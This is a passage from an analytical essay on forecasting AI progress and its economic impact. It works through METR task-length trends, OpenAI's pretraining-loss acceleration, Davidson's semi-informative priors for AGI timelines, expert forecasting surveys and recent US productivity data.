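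Erdil shows convincingly that a score near zero today is weak evidence about the next decade. His probability estimate is less convincing, because nothing we know about machine learning implies that each power of ten is equally likely. The failed extrapolations he cites were all too cautious, so they can't show how often people have expected too much progress.

### Extending the length of tasks

METR defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task that the system completes in half of its attempts. It measures a task's length by the average time of the skilled people who completed it. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for five hours or do five hours of anyone's job.

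GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example in a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, AXRP's *47* (2026). Before METR updated its chart in November 2026, the chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To extend the trend, we count the doublings to a target and multiply by the doubling time:

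months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length / 4.83 hours)

A 40-hour working week is 8.3 times as long as 4.83 hours. Reaching it takes 3.05 doublings, or 12 months. The table also gives dates based on METR's older, slower doubling time of seven months.

| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | Late 2026 | September 2027 |
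| 160 hours (a working month) | Mid-2027 | November 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | October 2028 | December 2030 |

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At four months per doubling, an error that large would move each date by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to better programmers, which might change the doubling time more.

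Successive doublings may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured partly over the 2-to-30-minute range could be too short for the longer tasks that matter now.

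### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, reported the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. The figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

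Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all tokens in the sample. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 60% gives 0.51.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, where Cotra now works, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. By these fits, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the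 previous three years. The scaling law makes this more surprising, because each doubling of a model's size or data should reduce loss by less than the one before.

Broad comparisons, such as those based on world output or the history of electricity, could not have shown this change inside one company's training runs. World output for 2026 won't be known until 2027, and the change would hardly show up in it.

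The cause matters a lot for forecasting, but the evidence doesn't establish it. If AI is helping to improve pretraining, the faster pace may continue or increase. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then got the gains from two years of research all at once. In that case, the pace should slow again once the company has caught up. Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, gives this explanation some support. As Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

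Part of the acceleration could also be measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of code is small and that the company may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier trend but couldn't have caused a break in 2026. The size of the break is also uncertain, and Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines.

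### How the same record could mislead a forecaster

Someone extending the 2022–2025 trend in February 2026 would have expected OpenAI's loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November. On METR's fitted line it fell by about 0.12, and the earlier figures showed no sign of this larger drop.

A forecaster who relied on loss before 2026 would have made a worse mistake. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so pretraining seemed to have stalled. But OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training rewards its successes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability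 and o3 scored 149.

Since February the mismatch has reversed. Loss has fallen much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break at that time. METR researchers hypothesize that a model's score also depends on how well it uses extra text while working on a problem, and that OpenAI's models have differed in this. Until someone tests this, a forecaster can't assume that seven times the progress in loss will bring seven times the progress in anything people use.

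### Short series and changes of pace

OpenAI's record covers 13 models over about four years, and METR's chart goes back only to 2019, while economic historians have estimates covering thousands of years. One reply is that AI's records cover a lot of growth in those few years. The task lengths on METR's chart rise from two seconds to 4 hours and 50 minutes, which is about 13 doublings. By Roodman's estimates, gross world product has doubled between 15 and 16 times since 10,000 BCE. If progress depends on how far a technology has come, the two series contain similar amounts of evidence, and AI's measurements are much better than estimates of ancient output. Fithian's finding weakens this reply somewhat, because some of AI's doublings were very easy to achieve.

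The trends also change speed. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time that companies started training models to reason. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

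Defenders of the machine-learning evidence can answer that researchers can investigate what causes breaks in AI's progress, while historians still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. The blogger nostalgebraist investigates one such break in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 instead, also by a factor of about two. On this reading, each company sped up once, and Anthropic did so later perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. Someone who looks only at the best model in the world may instead see an industry that keeps accelerating, which implies a very different forecast for 2027.

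### Tests and paid work

AI does better on tests than in jobs. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic checks in a standard programming test. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Companies can train AI heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the easiest tasks to put in a test. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, add that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years and that test questions leak into training data.

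A constant gap between AI's performance on tests and at work would do little harm to a forecast. Suppose that when the work has to meet a professional's standards, AI can handle only tasks a tenth as long as those it completes in tests. Closing that gap takes 3.3 doublings of task length, so at four months each, useful work arrives 13 months after the test result. The forecast fails if AI's judgement improves more slowly than its coding, because the delay then grows every year. METR has begun to test this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. But in the title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

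### Who supplies the numbers and the judgements

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its measurement, because the code is private. Pachocki also wants companies to use loss to set shared limits on how fast they advance. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, making loss an even worse guide to ability. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict.

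Independent forecasters may still share an outlook, since people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to study it, and some may generalise from how their own colleagues use it. Surveys reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the time it takes to deploy AI. However, the instructions in both cases were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how people reacted to the questions.

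The reply is that people close to the work know things nobody else does, and outsiders can check much of what they publish. ErnestScribbler could redo METR's analysis, and Cotra and Denain found the break in figures that OpenAI had released somewhat against its own interests.

A forecast is harder to check when it depends on judgements about the future. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses METR's task lengths to estimate when AI will take over all the coding at an AI company, and then estimates how much faster research will go. Current data don't settle how long a task AI must be able to finish before it can replace the programmers, or whether each doubling of task length will take more or less time than the last, so the model's users have to decide both.

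A much simplified version of the coding forecast shows how much these two choices matter. It starts at 4 hours and 50 minutes in November 2025, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Task length needed to replace programmers | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Each takes the same time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| A working year | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
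| 100 working years | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |

All nine results use the same measurements. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so that assumption can't hold for long either. The full model also needs estimates of computing power and AI's own contribution to research. Thomas Kwa of METR made a simpler version with eight parameters, and *Notes* gives its result as 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. One advantage of these models over an expert's hunch is that anyone who disagrees can change a parameter and see what happens.

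### From ability to output

None of these measurements shows how much an ability will add to economic output. Forecasters who rely on machine-learning evidence can reply that they are answering a different question, and that others can combine their forecast dates with an economic model. They can also point to AI research, where the companies that build the systems also use them, so they put new abilities to use with less delay.

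Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that suggested in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the study greatly shortened his estimate of the time until AI can do all AI research, but made him only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating after that. He thinks it also rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop extra research labour from helping, though the shortage could still appear later.

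If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting reinforcement learning late, AI's help with research explains less of it. Davidson argues that people who don't credit AI workers for the faster progress should instead conclude that each unit of research now produces more progress than they had thought. Higher returns to research would also strengthen the feedback loop, but only if they last, and a gain from adopting one new method may not.

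## Turning comparisons into probabilities and adding machine-learning evidence

Most of the comparisons so far don't produce a probability. For example, other ambitious fields took decades to reach their goals, but we can't tell from that alone how likely AI researchers are to reach theirs by 2036. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, proposed a rule for turning such comparisons into probabilities.

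Davidson imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College. This person has since learned only how much effort the field was making and that it hadn't yet achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money. The beliefs this person should hold form a prior, which forecasters can then adjust using what they know about AI itself.

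### A rule for years without success

Davidson starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise. After three sunrises, this gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth.

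By 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI. If we add two imaginary years to that record, one a success and one a failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%. But in 1956 the record would have contained only the two imaginary years, so the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If we count months instead of years, the chance in the first ten years becomes 99%.

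Davidson solves this by adding more imaginary failures. Before seeing any evidence, he chooses a first-trial probability *p*, the chance of success in the first year. The record then starts with 1/*p* imaginary trials, one of which succeeded.

1. After *n* real failures, the record has *n* + 1/*p* trials and still one success, so the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 1/*p*).
2. It fails with probability (*n* + 1/*p* − 1)/(*n* + 1/*p*).
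3. If it fails, *n* goes up by one, so the trial after that fails with probability (*n* + 1/*p*)/(*n* + 1/*p* + 1).
4. To get the chance of several failures in a row, we multiply these fractions. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so only the first numerator and the last denominator remain:

chance of *m* more failures = (*n* + 1/*p* − 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

Davidson's central value for *p* is 1/300. With 64 failures by 2020 and 16 more years until 2036, the chance of continued failure is (64 + 299)/(64 + 16 + 299) = 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

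The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few decades without it. Davidson therefore distrusts the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried and failed for so long. The record rules out high estimates, since even a *p* close to 1 gives only about 20% by 2036. But an estimate well below 5% must come mainly from a belief that AGI was always going to be very hard, or from evidence that the rule leaves out.

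### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose *p*:

| Reference class | What he takes from it | Value of *p* for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000, with a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, he expects fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years | Below 1/100 |
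| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumes there have been two | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved ones is solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most relevant, but its eleven cases are all successes, so he lowers his cautious estimate. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says others could reasonably choose values at least three times higher or lower.

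This choice affects the forecast more than any other. If *p* is 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%, and if *p* is 1/1,000, it is 1.5%. The reference class problem remains, but people who disagree about the right class can now see how much their disagreement changes the forecast, which is more useful than trading analogies.

Moving the starting date back thousands of years lowers the estimate only modestly if each year is weighted by its technological progress. One could argue for starting in 5000 BCE, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting all the years since then equally lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from the original 4.2% to 0.2%, but technology barely changed in most of those years. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as about 139 modern years, and the chance was 3.1%.

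### Counting research and computing instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although AI research used far more people and computers in 2020. Davidson therefore also tries counting effort. He assumes that every 1% increase in the total effort so far is equally likely to lead to AGI. Under this assumption, a field that has done 1,000 years of work must do another 1,000 to have the same chance of success as it had when going from 100 to 200.

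American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers. One year of growth in AI research therefore counts as about two and a half years of growth in American research overall.

Davidson measures computing by the largest amount used to develop a single AI system. He starts with what a dollar would buy in 1956 and ends with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Computing also became 100 billion times cheaper over that period, so the amount used grew by almost 18 orders of magnitude. To compare computing with research, he assumes that doubling all past research is worth five doublings of computing. He bases this on image recognition, where better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result 44-fold while total research roughly doubled.

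On these assumptions, each tenfold increase in computing counts as about 11 ordinary years of research. We can then put everything into the same rule, with *p* still at 1/300:

| What counts as effort | Ordinary years' worth, 1956–2020 | Ordinary years' worth, 2020–2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Research | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Computing, if the largest system costs $100 million by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
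| Computing, if it costs $100 billion by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

These simplified calculations come within about a percentage point of Davidson's own results. Including computing adds many more past failures, which lowers the chance of success per trial, but it also adds many more trials before 2036, and the added future trials have the larger effect. Both computing rows assume that a dollar will buy 100 times as much computing by 2036.

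When a reference-class forecast includes machine-learning evidence, the comparison with other technologies still sets *p*, but the growth of training compute determines how many trials there will be. Davidson admits that his isolated forecaster wouldn't know the image-recognition result.

His central estimate for computing is higher still, at 15%. It averages the calculation above, which gives about 10%, with three others based on the computation in a human lifetime or in evolution. The other three give 12%, 18% and 22%. The two highest count failures only after a system uses as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks. AI systems passed that point only shortly before 2020, so these two calculations disregard nearly all earlier failures.

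Davidson calculates an overall figure by giving the versions based on years, research and computing 30% of the weight each, and the possibility that AGI can't be built 10%. He then adjusts the weights according to the probability each version assigned to there being no AGI by 2020. For example, that probability is 61% with *p* at 1/100 and 94% with *p* at 1/1,000. If the two start with equal weight, they end up with 39% and 61%.

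Davidson arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and he considers anything from 1% to 18% reasonable for 2036. His low estimate gives half the weight to a calculation based on years, which yields 1.4%, 30% to one based on research, which yields 2.1%, and the rest to AGI being impossible. Both calculations use a version of the rule in which each failure counts double. The weighted sum is 0.7% + 0.6%, or 1.3%, and the same method gives just under 18% for his high estimate, so both match his range. The range shows how far the answer moves when Davidson changes his own judgements, and he says he set the weights by intuition. It is therefore not a statistical margin of error like the one for technology cost curves.

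### What the isolated forecaster doesn't know

The rule treats AI research as a series of separate attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to Davidson's method, objected that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the method useless.

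The assumption is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs, while keeping the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. With *p* at 1/300, needing two breakthroughs raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and needing a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The chance rises because AGI becomes less likely in the early decades and therefore more likely later.

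This works only because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how many breakthroughs are still missing. Suppose we knew that exactly three were missing, and that 64 years of work had failed to produce any of them. Even under Laplace's overoptimistic rule, each has only a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of getting all three is 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing. Knowing the state of AI research could therefore matter more than any choice of reference class.

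Davidson likewise says his method suits projects whose difficulty is deeply uncertain. He considers it a poor choice when forecasters can measure how much progress remains and how fast it is happening, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR tries to measure AI progress this way, using the length of tasks AI can complete, but people disagree about how long those tasks must be before an AI counts as AGI.

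The method also overstates the chance of AGI in the very near future because it doesn't account for what current systems clearly can't do. In 2021, Davidson suggested that forecasters who could rule out AGI before 2025 should count the years until then as failures in advance, which lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have since passed. On Davidson's original projections, the person in isolation, knowing nothing of AI's progress since 2021, would now think AGI by 2036 less likely than they did then.

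### Ways of combining the evidence

One way to add machine-learning evidence is to update the prior. Suppose a forecaster starts with Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 8 to 92, then judges that recent machine-learning results are five times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds become 40 to 92, or a probability of 30%. The same evidence raises Davidson's low estimate of 1% to 5%, and his high estimate of 18% to 52%. So the prior still matters a lot, even when the evidence is fairly strong.

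Choosing the number five is the difficult part. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can check what usually happens in the decade before it. A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts from the computing version of Davidson's rule has already allowed for growth in training compute, and should update only on growth faster or slower than the rate built into the rule, or on other kinds of results.

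Forecasters can also make separate forecasts and average them, with weights that vary by date. Measurements of current AI are most useful for the next few years, when the trends are least likely to have changed and forecasters can rule out some abilities altogether. By 2070 the companies, methods and measures may all be different, so it makes sense to give long-run history more weight for distant dates.

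Giving a model even a small weight can greatly change the forecast probability of an extreme outcome, as Roodman pointed out about his model of world output. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the weight to steady growth, under which the chance of an economic explosion by 2063 is 0.1%, and 10% to Roodman's model, under which the chance is about 97.5%. The weighted average is nearly 10%, about a hundred times the steady-growth figure, although the forecaster still thinks steady growth is by far the most likely outcome. With a 1% weight on Roodman's model, the average would be about 1%. The forecast probability of explosive growth therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to Roodman's model, and the model's poor fit to growth since 1990 is a reason not to give it much.

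Kokotajlo objects to averaging inside and outside views with intuitive weights, since the studies that support reference classes don't show that such averages are accurate. The objection also applies to Davidson's weights, although he publishes them with a tool that lets readers change them. His adjustment for past predictions partly answers it by reducing the weight of versions that predicted badly. But the adjustment uses only the fact that AGI hadn't arrived by 2020, which every version either gave a fairly high probability or accounted for with a late start date. More frequent predictions would be a much better test.

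### Asking about AI and the economy separately

A forecaster can split the question and use each kind of evidence for the part it suits, instead of averaging. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. They first asked how capable AI would be by 2030, and then how fast the American economy would grow at each level of capability.

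The survey describes three scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly people would use it.

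On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth, averaged over five years. The AI experts include 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The superforecasters have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
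|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 69 | 52 | 38 | 401 |
| Growth in 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect in the medium term. Assuming rapid progress, the forecast rises to around 4%. No group's median forecast is close to the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

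The economists' answers are consistent. Their median growth forecasts to 2030 are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5, or 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast.

To explain why such capable AI would add so little to growth, the economists most often cited slow adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. So they based their growth forecasts largely on broad comparisons, even when the survey told them to assume very capable AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, so the sample may be unusual in other ways.

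### Do people disagree about AI or about economics?

In a 2025 comparison of forecasts of AI's economic effects, Cunningham concluded that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Published forecasts make very different assumptions about AI. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that generative AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.5% by 2035. In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year in an economy that already has AGI.

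Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they broke down the variance in the economists' growth forecasts to 2030. About 84% of the variance reflects each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for the other 16%, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3%.

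The calculation probably understates disagreement about AI. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so some disagreement about AI's abilities counts as disagreement about economics. This can't matter much for 2030, because the economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart. The understatement could be larger for 2050, because the scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not how much it improves afterwards. People who imagine different progress over those twenty years will seem to disagree about economics.

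Still, the rapid scenario is strong evidence that much of the disagreement is about economics. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, yet the economists expect growth of 3.3%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth exceeds 30% once AI can replace people in nearly all work. Much of that gap must come from different views about adoption and bottlenecks.

Changing the economists' numbers makes the two conclusions easier to reconcile. Someone might take the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 as a reason to raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 60%. Someone else might expect rapid progress to bring growth of 10% a year instead of 3.3%. The table shows the overall growth forecast to 2030 in each case, keeping the relative weights of the other two scenarios the same.

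| | 3.3% growth if progress is rapid | 10% growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 14% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 60% chance of rapid progress | 2.9% | 6.9% |

The much higher chance of rapid progress adds 0.4 points to growth for someone who expects small economic effects and 3.5 points for someone who expects large ones. Disagreement about AI's abilities therefore matters a great deal among people who think very capable AI would transform the economy, but hardly at all among economists who think it wouldn't. Cunningham's comparison included AI industry forecasts that were higher than those of the survey's AI experts, which may be why it pointed to AI's abilities as the main dispute.

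## How the two kinds of forecast have fared

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Forecasts of AI's economic effects have barely been tested yet, because economic growth so far is consistent with nearly all of them.

### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2021 the best AI system solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a median estimate of 52% for 2025, with a range of about 40% to 60%. By then AI was solving 97.3% of a 500-problem version of the test, so it had improved about twice as much as forecast. The platform didn't let people enter very wide ranges, so the forecasters may have been less sure than their range suggests, but it would have had to be more than four times as wide to include the result.

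This question had a usable reference class, unlike the arrival of advanced AI. AI researchers have produced many benchmarks, and a forecaster can look up how long scores on earlier ones took to rise from low to nearly perfect.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, and the institute has scored the 38 whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

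| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The gold medal surprised both groups most. (Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet on the same contest.)

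The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps only because they expected faster technological progress in general. They did worse on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. When experts answered questions in their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate overall as the superforecasters.

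AI has since gone well past all of these questions. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks at the Olympiad (Chen, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each scored 35 out of 42 the year before. Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026). AI also appears to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites this as an example of AI speeding up research.

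Forecasters in the tournament also answered a more ambitious question that is still open, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

### Trend lines against human judgement

The institute also compared the participants with two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Skill did matter, since a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants.

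Most of the scored questions were about other subjects, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the results are some evidence from outside AI that extending a trend works at least as well as asking an expert. But they cover only two or three years. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities, or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both rules do well on those.

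Evidence over longer periods is harder to use. Tests of cost curves on dozens of technologies compared rules only with one another, not with expert forecasts. Von Foerster's population curve, whose date for infinite population passed in November 2026, did well for about thirty years before it failed, so even a long good record doesn't guarantee future accuracy.

The tournament tested extending trends as a forecasting method, but it didn't settle whether to extend trends in world output or in benchmark scores. None of this therefore favours broad comparisons over machine-learning evidence.

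### Growth since ChatGPT

The table shows the latest official figures for the United States. The output figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity figures, which measure output per hour worked in businesses other than farms, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Measure | Growth |
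|---|---|
| GDP, third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | 4.3% |
| Productivity, third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | 4.9% |
| Productivity, compared with a year earlier | 2.4% |
| Productivity, yearly average since late 2019 | 2.3% |
| Productivity, yearly average from 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Productivity, yearly average since 1947 | 2.2% |

The third quarter was strong, but growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. GDP grew at a rate of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Over the longer period, productivity has grown clearly faster than it did before the pandemic and about as fast as its average since 1947.

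Here is how some forecasts from the last few years compare:

| Forecast | What it predicted | Comparison so far |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds 0.07 points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) | Too small to detect |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | AI adds 0.68 points a year | Detectable only over several years |
| Survey of economists, 2025–26 | GDP grows by 2.5% a year to 2029 | Business output grew by 2.6% in the past year |
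| Anthropic's scenarios, 2026 | GDP grows by 2.4% to 15.4% in 2030 | The scenarios nearly coincide until 2027 |

The two forecasts from 2024 differ tenfold, but it isn't yet possible to tell from the data which is more accurate. They are 0.6 percentage points a year apart, and revisions to the data can be half that large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth over the past year at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and then raised the estimate to 2.4%.

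Forecasts of explosive growth have also not been disproved, mostly because they cover such long periods. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that explosive growth had about an even chance of happening by 2100, and a few years of ordinary growth are hardly evidence against that. In a shorter-term forecast, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found that AI had so far had a minimal effect on economy-wide productivity, but that the effect this decade "could be quite large".

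Some years ago the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon bet $400 on how fast productivity would grow this decade (Marketplace, 2025). Brynjolfsson, the optimist, is ahead so far, but he could win even if AI contributed little to the growth.

### What data centres add to output

Building data centres raises output whether or not AI turns out to be useful. But it raises American output by much less than companies spend, because most of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $100 on servers and $75 of that goes to foreign manufacturers, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25.

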